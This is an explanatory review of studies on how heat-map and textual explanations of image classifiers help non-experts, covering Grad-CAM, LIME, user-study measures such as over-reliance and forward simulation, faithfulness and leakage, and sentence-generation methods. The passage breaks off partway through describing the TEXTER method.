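# Visual and textual explanations of image classifiers: what helps non-experts understand them

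## What is being compared, and how is understanding measured?

An image classifier is a model that takes in a picture and gives a score to each of a fixed set of labels, such as bird species or diseases. It learns from large collections of labelled pictures, and what it learns is stored as millions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons for its decisions. Researchers in explainable AI have therefore built methods that attach an explanation to each decision. These explanations can be pictures, usually heat maps laid over the image, or sentences, and some systems show both. Experiments on whether people without training do best with both differ in what they show people, whom they recruit and what they count as success.

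### One photograph, four explanations

In an invented example, a photograph shows a black bird with a red shoulder patch, perched on a reed. The classifier receives the photograph as a grid of numbers that represent each pixel's colour. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, describe the usual design as two stages: the first turns pixels into features, and the second turns features into a label. In this example, the classifier gives red-winged blackbird a score of 0.86, common grackle 0.09 and anything else very little, so it labels the bird a red-winged blackbird, but the scores don't explain why it chose that label.

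A heat map would colour the same photograph to mark the regions that counted most towards the label, with bright red over the shoulder fading to blue over the reeds. A textual explanation might read: "This is a red-winged blackbird because it has a black body and a red patch on the shoulder." A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different label: "If the shoulder patch had been black, the label would have been common grackle." It can also be a photograph edited in that way. A combined explanation would show the heat map and the textual explanation together.

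### Form and content

The heat map and the sentence differ in content as well as form. The heat map shows where the evidence lies, and the sentence describes what that evidence is. In principle, a picture or words could convey either kind of information.

| Content | As a picture | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Where the evidence lies | Heat map, bright over the shoulder | "The shoulder region counted most." |
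| What the evidence is | Close-up of the patch with its outline drawn | "The bird has a red shoulder patch." |
| What would change the answer | Photograph edited so that the patch is black | "With a black patch, the label would have been common grackle." |
| Which known cases look similar | Four training photographs of similar birds | "It resembles training photographs of male red-winged blackbirds." |

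Most studies that compare a heat map with a sentence change both the format of the explanation and the information it gives. For example, the heat map may highlight the shoulder without showing whether colour, shape or texture mattered there, while the sentence identifies the red patch as the evidence. If people do better with the sentence, the benefit may come from the use of words or from the added information. Existing methods contribute to this confusion. Wan and colleagues observe that visual explanations tend to divide an image into regions, while textual ones break a category down into concepts.

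Separating the effects of content and format requires a study that presents the same information in different formats, and the clearest examples come from outside image classification. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) explained the output of a cancer-risk calculator to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. The content of the explanations came from two methods of calculating how much each patient factor contributed. The simpler method resets one factor to a healthy baseline and records how the risk changes. Some participants saw its results as a bar chart and others as a list of sentences. Overall, participants reported understanding the simpler method better, but among the public the difference almost vanished when the researchers compared only the charts (0.04 points on a scale from 0 to 10).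 The public rated the sentences about one point higher than the chart of the same numbers, while the medical students showed no such preference for text. These ratings are all self-reported. The study also included an objective quiz, but its analysis pooled the two formats, so it cannot show whether the public understood the sentences better or only felt that they did.

In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked 213 people to adjust a virtual egg cooker, with advice given as a bar chart, a list of rules or a sentence. Each format improved on no explanation, and none did better than the others. This finding may not carry over to photographs, because the length of a bar can be written as a number in a sentence, but a coloured patch on a heat map has no exact equivalent in words. When a heat map and a sentence about an image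 produce different results, the two explanations therefore usually differ in content as well as format.

### Who counts as a non-expert

The word "non-expert" covers people who have little in common. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to labels such as "layperson" and "end user" because doctors and patients can both fall under them while needing quite different things from an explanation. They separate knowledge of machine learning from knowledge of the data domain, the subject that the images are about. (Their full scheme also includes knowledge of the social setting, and it distinguishes textbook knowledge from practical skill and lived experience.)

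When the image is a chest X-ray, a lay person knows little about either the subject or machine learning. A medical student usually knows just as little about machine learning but has some knowledge of the subject. A radiologist is an expert in the subject but may know no more about machine learning than the lay person does. A software engineer may know a lot about machine learning but little about chest X-rays. A person's subject expertise depends on the image, since most radiologists have no special knowledge of blackbirds.

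Study participants vary widely in how much they know about the task and about machine learning. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, and treated them as non-experts in that task. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, chose graduates in information technology, who had an advantage in machine-learning knowledge. Such differences in background can affect results. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes an experiment with two tasks, one on which participants had relevant knowledge and one on which they had none. The usefulness of the various explanation types depended heavily on the task.

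### The outcome measures, on ten images

Kayser and colleagues sort evaluations by whether they measure people's preferences, people's ability to predict the model's output, or how well person and model perform together. An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Ten photographs each show either a red-winged blackbird or a common grackle, and the classifier labels seven correctly and three wrongly. Ana sees each label with a heat map, Ben sees it with a sentence, and both then give a final answer. Since there are only two species, rejecting a label means choosing the other one. Ana accepts five of the seven right labels and one of the three wrong ones. Ben accepts all seven right labels and two of the wrong ones. In a separate round, both try to predict the classifier's output on ten new photographs with the same mix of right and wrong labels.

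| Measure | Formula | Ana (heat maps) | Ben (sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | predictions that match the classifier's label ÷ all images | 8/10 | 7/10 |
| Team accuracy | correct final answers ÷ all images | 7/10 | 8/10 |
| Over-reliance | wrong labels accepted ÷ all wrong labels | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Appropriate trust | right labels accepted ÷ all right labels, with wrong labels rejected ÷ all wrong labels | 5/7 and 2/3 | 7/7 and 1/3 |
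| Preference | average rating of the explanations, from 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 |

Ben's team accuracy is higher than Ana's, even though his over-reliance is twice hers, because he accepts nearly every label and the classifier is usually right. On a harder set, where the classifier gets six images out of ten wrong, Ana would average about 69% and Ben 60% if each accepted right and wrong labels at the same rates as before. A gain in team accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation helps people catch mistakes, unless the study also reports results for the wrong labels separately.

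This is why the denominator for over-reliance contains only the images that the classifier gets wrong. Dividing by all ten images would give Ben a harmless-looking 20%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses this denominator, and computes under-reliance in the same way, as the share of correct labels that people fail to adopt. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the same overall rate of agreement can lead to very different scores. The classifier is right two-thirds of the time, and people follow it two-thirds of the time. The team scores 100% if people override only the classifier's errors, but 33.3% if they override only its correct answers.

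Measuring appropriate trust requires two numbers for the same reason. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. A questionnaire item such as "I trust this system" cannot measure that ability, because a high score is desirable only if the system is trustworthy.

Another weakness of agreement as a measure is that people can agree with the classifier without relying on it. Ben, for example, may have recognised a blackbird before he looked at the label. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites studies that address this by recording a first answer and counting how often people switch. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) scores switching separately according to who was right. Its first score is the share of cases in which the person switched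 to the classifier's answer, among those where the person began wrong and the classifier was right. The second is the share in which the person kept their own answer, among those where the person began right and the classifier was wrong. Researchers cannot compute either score if a study collects only final answers.

Forward simulation comes closest to a test of understanding, but people can score well on it without understanding the classifier. Someone who knows birds and assumes that the classifier does too will always predict that it names the true species. On Ben's ten photographs, that strategy would score 7/10, the same as Ben did. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, found that people reason this way. Participants who saw no explanation predicted 85% of the classifier's correct labels but 33%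 of its errors. With example images and heat maps, participants predicted 79% of the correct labels and 44% of the errors.

To block this shortcut, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs and told participants so. People first studied examples without explanations and predicted the model's output on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again, so any improvement had to come from the explanations. The cases they predicted never included explanations, which could have revealed the answer.

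### Faithfulness, plausibility and leakage

None of the measures above shows whether an explanation is true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. If the blackbird classifier had relied on the reeds, because most blackbirds in its training pictures sat on them, the sentence about the red patch would be unfaithful. It would still be plausible, because a birdwatcher would identify the bird by that patch.

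An explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its reading of a text by highlighting words. It highlights random meaningful words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust the odd-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. High team accuracy can therefore show that an explanation is useful, but testing whether it is faithful requires experiments on the model.

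Leakage is a particular problem for forward simulation. The sentence "This is a red-winged blackbird because..." contains the label, so a reader can predict the output without understanding why the classifier chose it. Textual explanations are especially prone to this because they often name or paraphrase the label. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied leakage in language tasks, using a language model in place of a human observer. It estimated that human-written explanations gave away the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

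They do not treat leakage as a fault in itself, only as something to control for. Their score, known as LAS, starts with one number per example: whether the observer predicts correctly with the input and the explanation (1 or 0), minus whether the observer predicts correctly with the input alone. They average this difference separately over the explanations that leak, meaning those from which the observer can predict the output without seeing the input, and over those that do not:

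LAS = ½ × (average gain on leaking examples + average gain on non-leaking examples)

An explanation that merely repeats an answer the observer could already guess adds nothing to the score.

### Why liking an explanation is weak evidence

Hase and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate the explanations on a five-point scale. The ratings did not track LAS. The best predictor of a rating was whether the explanation alone gave away the answer; explanations that did were rated roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points higher. People seem to have rewarded explanations for stating the conclusion firmly. Hase and Bansal had found a similar gap in tests on film reviews and income records. Four explanation methods shown together earned some of the highest ratings but produced no clear gain in people's ability to predict the model's output. Higher ratings were not associated with more correct predictions either,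 though with 39 completed tests the study could have missed a modest link.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, found the same split with photographs. Their participants judged whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a given percentage, with advice from a simulated AI. The AI explained its advice with either four pictures of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the list and 65% trusted it more. When the advice was right, people did about equally well with either kind. When it was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the pictures and 48% with the list. The question had only two answers, so every incorrect answer in these cases matched the AI's wrong advice, and over-reliance was therefore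 higher with the list.

A separate group of 183 people did a forward simulation task with nearly the same materials, predicting the AI's answer instead of giving their own. In this group, 62% preferred the pictures, and prediction accuracy was 64% with either kind of explanation. This test reversed the preference and did not show the difference in catching errors. The researchers suspect that mental effort is the reason, because predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone judging a plate of food can skip it and take the advice. The pictures showed similar cases while the list named ingredients, so form and content changed together, and the result is not evidence that pictures work better than words.

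Explanations can also differ in ways that people's ratings don't show. Kares and colleagues compared three ways of computing heat maps with 166 participants and found no difference in trust or satisfaction, although one of the three helped people judge the classifier's accuracy better than the others did. Ratings are still useful because people may not read an explanation they dislike. Buçinca and colleagues recommend collecting ratings alongside measures of performance.

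## What does a heat map show, and what do non-experts learn from it?

Researchers can compute a heat map in several ways, and the method determines what the colours mean. Two of the most widely used methods are Grad-CAM, which uses numbers inside the classifier, and LIME, which uses only its outputs. Kares and colleagues counted about 23,000 citations for each by April 2025.

### How Grad-CAM works

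Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM for convolutional neural networks, then the standard type of image classifier. Such a network passes a photograph through a series of convolutional layers. Each layer applies many small filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. In the last convolutional layer, the patterns can correspond to parts of objects, such as a wing or a beak. The network then merges the feature maps into label scores and loses the positions. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer because its patterns are the most meaningful ones that still have a location.

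The first step gives each feature map a weight for the chosen label. For every cell in the map, the method computes a gradient, which is the rate at which the label's score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly. The weight is the average of these gradients:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the label's score before the network turns scores into probabilities, Aₖ(i, j) is the number in row i and column j of feature map k, and Z is the number of cells. The weight is positive if more of this pattern would raise the score and negative if more of it would lower the score.

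The second step multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and replaces every negative total with zero:

heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

Suppose the last layer has only two feature maps, each a 2×2 grid, and the label is red-winged blackbird. The first filter responds to red patches, and its map has a 4 at top left, over the bird's shoulder. The second responds to long tails, which are typical of grackles, and its map has a 3 at bottom right. Each map's weight is the average of its gradients. If the first map's gradients are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, its weight is 0.5. If the second map's are −0.5, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, its weight is −0.2.

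| Cell | Red-patch map | Long-tail map | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −0.2 × 3 = −0.6 | 0 |

Only the top left stays lit. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the photograph and colours it. Real grids are larger than this one but still coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues used grids of 14 by 14 cells, so on a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels.

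They removed the negative totals because those regions probably belong to other labels, and they found that maps made without this step located objects less accurately. However, the finished map doesn't distinguish evidence against a label from no evidence. In the example, the bottom-right cell, where the long tail lowered the score, looks exactly like the two empty cells.

To check faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images one at a time, recorded how much the score changed, and compared these changes with the Grad-CAM maps. The rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would mean that both methods put the regions in the same order of importance. Guided Backpropagation, an older method that traces fine outlines, had a correlation of 0.168. Grad-CAM was more faithful by this test, but its maps still differed a lot from the measured effects of hiding regions.

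### LIME: hiding patches of the image

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a classifier's score by hiding regions of the image. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) describes the image version in three steps. Software first splits the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. It then makes many copies of the photograph with different patches greyed out and runs each copy through the classifier. Finally, it fits a simple formula that predicts the score from which patches are visible, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original. The formula gives each patch a weight, and the display shows the patches with the highest weights. If the score for blackbird falls whenever the shoulder is grey, the shoulder gets a high weight. LIME works on any classifier because it does not need access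 to the internal numbers, but the result depends on where the borders between patches fall. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that image noise and partly hidden objects can produce misleading patches.

### What a heat map leaves out

Both methods show locations, but a location rarely identifies the property that mattered. In an example from Selvaraju and colleagues, a network labelled a photograph "tiger cat". The Grad-CAM map covered the cat but was too coarse to show why the network had chosen this kind of cat. They multiplied it by a Guided Backpropagation map, and the result, Guided Grad-CAM, highlighted the stripes, ears and eyes. A viewer still has to guess whether the stripes mattered for their colour, spacing or contrast with the fur.

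A heat map cannot explain a decision based on a property that has no specific location in the image. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a classifier labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no selection of patches can explain the decision, because the tone is everywhere. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, make the same point about contrast and lighting. They add that a map is nearly useless when a classifier has missed an object. If the classifier misses a horse because its legs are out of view, a person could say so, but the map shows very little colour, because there is nothing to mark where the legs would have been. A map also doesn't show how far the classifier's score would fall if a marked feature disappeared.

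A heat map for one label also doesn't show why that label scored higher than another. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a photograph of an acoustic guitar that Google's Inception network had labelled "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32 against 0.24 for "acoustic guitar". LIME highlighted the fretboard, among other patches, and they took this as the reason for the mistake. But acoustic guitars have fretboards too, so the highlighting makes "electric guitar" understandable without explaining why it scored higher than the correct label. Researchers can compute a second map for the lower-scoring label, and Selvaraju and colleagues also reverse the sign of the gradients to mark regions that count against a label. The viewer still has to work out what in those regions separates the two labels.

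### Can people predict the classifier better with heat maps?

Alqaraawi and colleagues gave a forward simulation task to 64 people with a technical background, whose knowledge of machine learning they did not control. The classifier was VGG16, a 2014 design, which they had retrained to detect 20 kinds of object. Participants predicted whether it would report a cat in seven new photographs and a horse in seven others. Each new photograph came with 12 similar training photographs: six that the classifier had got right, three in which it had missed the animal and three in which it had reported an animal that wasn't there. Half of the participants saw heat maps on these examples. Nobody saw heat maps of the new photographs, so the maps could not reveal the answer.

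Participants with heat maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference was small in practical terms and only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The classifier reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, so a person who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%. Participants didn't know this proportion in advance, but the examples had a similar one.

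The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants also listed the features they thought the classifier used. With heat maps, 84% of these features were things a map can mark, such as legs, ears or an outline. Without heat maps, the share was 55%, and people mentioned the background or colour more often. Knowing that legs matter evidently didn't tell people whether the classifier would find the horse in a new photograph, where the legs might be smaller or half hidden.

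Yang and colleagues collected enough data to separate the effect of heat maps from that of example photographs. They assigned 631 crowd workers to 15 versions of a forward simulation task, in which each person saw 150 photographs and chose which of two labels the classifier ResNet-50 had given each one. Some versions used the labels' real names, and others called them "Category A" and "Category B". Some included four example photographs, which the researchers had chosen either at random or because they expected them to help. Some included heat maps, shown either as a colour overlay or as a blur over the unimportant regions. Participants tended to assume that the classifier would see what they saw.

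Across these versions, heat maps made people better at predicting the classifier's errors and worse at predicting its correct labels. Compared with random examples, helpful examples improved predictions of the correct labels but had no reliable effect on predictions of the errors. The researchers suggest that heat maps reveal when the classifier focuses on an odd part of the image. For example, the classifier labelled a photograph of a barn "flagpole", and the map gave more weight to the weathervane on top of the building than to the building. A person who knows what barns look like can see that something has gone wrong.

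This experiment is a limited test of understanding because people had to predict the classifier's label for the same photograph that the heat map covered, and the software had computed the heat map for that label. Someone who saw the weathervane lit up could pick "flagpole" without learning anything about the next photograph, so some of the gain may come from the answer leaking through the heat map.

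The other feature is the proportion of errors. The classifier was wrong on 100 of the 150 photographs. With helpful examples and heat maps together, people's overall accuracy at predicting its labels rose from 49.8% to 55.0%, because they improved on the errors and got worse on the correct labels, and there were twice as many errors. If people kept the same success rates with a classifier that was right 75% of the time, they would predict about 72% of its labels without explanations and 70% with them. The explanations would no longer improve overall accuracy once the classifier was right on more than about 64% of the photographs.

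People with some experience of machine learning did not clearly do better. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) reports a study in which 43 of them did two tasks with ResNet18 classifiers that detected buses and trains. In the model selection task, participants saw the outputs of two classifiers and judged which was more likely to be right on new photographs. One had learned from wrong labels and in effect detected cars. In the counterfactual simulation task, they predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change the classifier's answer.

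Participants without heat maps scored 67.8% on model selection and 56.9% on counterfactual simulation. None of the six groups with heat maps differed significantly from them on either task. However, each group had only about six people, so the study can't rule out a useful or harmful effect. Scores also varied widely between groups. With SmoothGrad, a method that marks individual pixels, participants scored 80.0% on model selection when they saw maps only on the training examples and 48.9% when they also saw them on the test photographs.

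Kares and colleagues compared three types of heat map using a larger sample. They had no group without heat maps, so their study can show which type is better but not whether any of them is better than no heat map. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants studied three photographs with heat maps, estimated how often ResNet50 recognised that kind of object and predicted which of six further photographs it would label correctly. Those who saw Grad-CAM maps misjudged the classifier's accuracy by 18 percentage points on average. The error was about two points larger with Guided Backpropagation and three with LIME. On individual photographs, Grad-CAM users made wrong predictions 37% of the time, about three points less than LIME users.

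Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven mathematical measures of map quality that Kares and colleagues computed. A developer who chose a heat map by those measures would not have picked the one that helped people most.

### Can people judge whether a label is right?

People who use a classifier mostly need to know whether to accept its answer, and seldom want to predict it. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested how well 320 lay people could judge whether a classifier was right. The classifier, ResNet-34, correctly labels 73% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, mostly of objects and animals. Participants saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence score, and decided whether the label was correct. About half of them judged photographs from across ImageNet, and the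 rest judged photographs of dogs labelled by breed.

One group saw only this. Two groups saw heat maps, one from Grad-CAM and the other from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the region that best supports the label on its own. Another group saw a map from a program that marks the most eye-catching object in a photograph without using the classifier. The last group saw nearest neighbours, the three training photographs with the same label that were most similar to the new one in the classifier's internal numbers. Two-thirds of the labels were wrong, and half of the wrong ones were for photographs that the researchers had subtly altered to fool the classifier.

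| Shown with the label and confidence score | Team accuracy, all ImageNet categories | Team accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Nearest neighbours did significantly better than Grad-CAM on the wide range of categories. On dog breeds, both nearest neighbours and Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than no explanation.

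Heat maps look better when the mix of photographs is more realistic. Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photographs and reweighted the rest to match how often the classifier is right in practice. On ImageNet, a rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence score was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people with heat maps reached up to 88.8%. On dog breeds, the same rule scored 81.1%. People with confidence scores alone did worse than the rule, as did people who also had heat maps. Only people with nearest neighbours beat it, at 82.9%.

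The gain on ImageNet is good evidence that heat maps can help lay people decide whether to accept a label, but weaker evidence that they do so by explaining the classifier. The map of the eye-catching object contained no information about the classifier, yet the people who saw it also beat the confidence rule, and in the main comparison they did not differ significantly from those who saw real heat maps. Some of the benefit may come simply from drawing attention to the object. People who saw this map also tended to reject more labels than other participants, which helps when the label is wrong.

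The researchers think the results were weak because heat maps often highlighted the main object whether the label was right or wrong. If the classifier mistakes one dog breed for another, the map still covers part of the dog's body. Nearest neighbours give people other images to compare with the one being classified. When the classifier labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", three photographs of lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater didn't have. This worked less well with dogs, because the neighbours were often of a breed so similar that lay people could not see the difference.

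### Do heat maps overwhelm lay people?

One possible reason for these modest results is that a dense heat map contains more than people can process, so they misuse it or ignore it (Karran, Demazure and colleagues, 2022, *Designing for Confidence*). If so, reading a heat map should take measurable effort or time, and simpler maps should work better. But people can also draw the wrong conclusion from a heat map without any sense of strain, or read it correctly when it doesn't contain what they need. Simplifying the map would do little in either case.

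Few studies have measured mental effort directly. Karran and colleagues measured the pupil size of 19 people, since pupils widen when a task takes more mental effort. The participants looked at the output of Xception, another convolutional network, with three styles of map: a cloud of points, a Grad-CAM heat map and an outline. Each style appeared either over the photograph or separately on a black background. Pupil size varied with both the style and the placement, and an earlier analysis of the same data had found that maps over the photograph took less effort. This supports the modest design rule of putting the map on the photograph so that people needn't look back and forth. The study had no condition without a map and no test of understanding, so it doesn't show that heat maps overload people. It also gives conflicting accounts of which style took the least effort.

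In an online version, Karran and colleagues asked 206 people, 61 of whom considered themselves experts in AI or data, how confident they were that the system would identify the next picture. The researchers had expected the clean outline to inspire the most confidence, but the cloud of points, the busiest of the three styles, narrowly scored highest, with 4.85 on a seven-point scale against 4.73 for the outline. When the map lay over the photograph, the three styles did not differ significantly. These ratings measure confidence rather than understanding, but people who felt swamped by detail would probably not have rated the most detailed map highest.

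The experiments on understanding also give little support to the overload theory. In the fullest version of Yang and colleagues' task, each question showed ten images: the photograph, four examples and a heat map for each of the five. People who saw all ten predicted the classifier's behaviour better overall than people who saw only the photograph. Their scores also varied more from person to person, so the display may have been too much for some of them. Blurring the unimportant regions, which leaves less to look at, worked no better than the colour overlay. Kares and colleagues scored their maps for complexity in two ways and found no consistent link between plainer maps and better estimates of accuracy. After instructions and two practice rounds, 96% of their participants agreed that they understood well how to use the maps. Participants then got more than a third of their predictions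 wrong, which looks more like overconfidence than overload.

However, these results come from fairly clean maps. Nguyen and colleagues dropped three methods after a pilot study because their maps were too noisy to be useful, and Im and colleagues chose Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad partly because they gave the simplest maps. Noisier maps may well overwhelm people, but researchers have tended to remove them before the main experiment. Answering times would also help show whether heat maps overwhelm people, but these studies concentrated on accuracy.

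There is better evidence that people misread heat maps. In Im and colleagues' blurring task, if the classifier detected no bus or train in the original photograph, blurring didn't change its answer. Of the participants without heat maps, 83% described this simple pattern, compared with 12.5% of those with Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad maps. Some participants with maps instead proposed elaborate theories, such as that the classifier "looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern". The groups were small (83% is about five people out of six), but the difference was large. The maps seem to have drawn attention to details of single photographs and away from a pattern that was visible in the answers alone.

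Im and colleagues also created artificial heat maps using fixed rules, so that in the model selection task the difference between the two classifiers' maps always indicated the correct classifier. People who saw these maps throughout still chose the wrong classifier about a quarter of the time, and their interpretations of the maps varied widely. Missing information can't explain these mistakes, because the maps contained everything people needed to choose correctly.

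For ordinary heat maps, though, the best-supported explanation for their failure is that they leave out information people need. This accounts for the results on dog breeds, where the map covered the animal whether the label was right or wrong, and on missed horses, where it showed almost nothing. It also fits a small follow-up by Nguyen and colleagues with 11 machine-learning researchers. On ImageNet photographs, the five who used Grad-CAM judged 68.0% of the labels correctly, and the six who used nearest neighbours judged 76.7% correctly. The experts did not do much better with heat maps than the lay participants did, as they should have if heat maps failed mainly because they overwhelm beginners.

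### When the location is enough

If a heat map is weak because it gives only locations, it should work best when a location is all the viewer needs, as in the best-known demonstration. Ribeiro and colleagues used 20 photographs to train a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf stood on snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed 27 people ten of its decisions, including a husky on snow that it had labelled a wolf, first without explanations and then with LIME explanations. After people saw the explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

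The test had no control group, so some participants might have spotted the snow on a second look anyway. Ribeiro and colleagues present the image test as evidence about practitioners and base their claims about non-experts on separate tests with text. Alqaraawi and colleagues also object that a choice between two labels with one glaring flaw is weak evidence about more complex classifiers. Still, the heat map is useful here because anyone who sees the snow lit up and the animal dark knows that the classifier is using the wrong evidence, without needing to know whether the snow's colour or texture mattered.

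Selvaraju and colleagues found a less artificial flaw in the same way. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, and Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added more female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The researchers viewed the maps themselves and knew how to act on what they saw.

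They also asked 54 untrained crowd workers to compare heat maps from two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, on photographs that both had labelled correctly. The workers rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favoured VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. Because the two networks had given identical labels, the workers could judge them only by their maps, and on average they favoured the more accurate network with either kind of map.

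## How are textual explanations written, and do they describe the classifier?

A sentence could name the colour, shape or texture that mattered, which a heat map leaves out. But an ordinary image classifier learned from pictures and labels and cannot write sentences, so the words must come from elsewhere. They can come from people's descriptions of photographs, a model that matches images with text, captions for individual neurons, or a general-purpose AI model that can write about pictures. The explanation is faithful only if its words are tied to the classifier's own calculations.

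### Learning from human sentences

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, distinguished two kinds of explanation. Introspection explains how a network computed its output ("because filter 2 has a high activation"). Justification describes visible evidence that fits the label ("because it has red eyes"). They chose justification because they thought it might be more useful to people who know little about computer vision.

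The sentence generator received the classifier's numerical features for a photograph, together with the predicted label, and wrote one word at a time. It learned from 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each with five sentences that people had written to describe the bird, without reference to any classifier. The generator was trained to reproduce these sentences, and it also earned a reward when a separate program could identify the species from the generated sentence alone. The reward favoured distinctive details, such as a red eye, over details that many species share.

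Neither goal involves the classifier's reasons. A generator can largely meet both by learning what people usually mention for each species, and its sentence can then follow the label even when the photograph shows something different. When Hendricks and colleagues paired a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", a very colourful bird, the generated sentence mentioned colours that were not in the photograph.

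Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences from five versions of the system on 91 photographs, with 1 as the best rank. The full version had the best average rank, 2.78, followed by a version that received only the label and not the photograph, at 2.92. The bird watchers evidently found a generic description of the species almost as good as a sentence fitted to the photograph, so their rankings are not evidence that the sentences describe the classifier.

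Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, acknowledged that the earlier generator could mention features typical of a species but absent from the photograph, so they added a checking step. The generator writes 100 candidate sentences, a second model looks for each phrase (such as "red beak") in the photograph, and a third network, the phrase-critic, scores how well the phrases fit. The system keeps the best sentence. This removes many false statements about the photograph, but the sentence it keeps may still be false about the classifier. The researchers call the results "rationalizations".

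### Matching the classifier's features to words

Another approach starts from the classifier's internal numbers and looks for words that fit them. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned images. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a text. Training brings the lists for matching images and texts close together.

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found that a simple linear formula can translate another classifier's features into CLIP's:

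h(z) = Wz + b

Here z is the list of numbers that the classifier computes just before it scores the labels. Training adjusts W and b to bring h(z) as close as possible to CLIP's numbers for the same photograph. The method, Text-To-Concept, can then compare h(z) with CLIP's numbers for any phrase by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Moayeri and colleagues used it to search and summarise collections of images, and to make classifiers recognise new categories.

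One weakness of Text-To-Concept for explaining single decisions is that z represents the whole photograph, including things that had no effect on the label. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) applied Text-To-Concept to a photograph that a classifier had labelled "cat", and the explanation was "cushions". For a photograph labelled "person", the three best phrases were "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel".

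Their own method, TEXTER, tries to isolate the features behind the label before it looks for words:

1. An added network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites the classifier's features as a longer list in which most entries are zero. The remaining entries, or neurons, tend to correspond to clearer patterns than the original features do.
2. A method called integrated gradients calculates how much each neuron contributed to the label's score. It raises the neurons from zero to their actual values in 100 steps, averages the gradient of the score over those steps, and multiplies the average by the neuron's value. TEXTER keeps the six neurons with the highest contributions.
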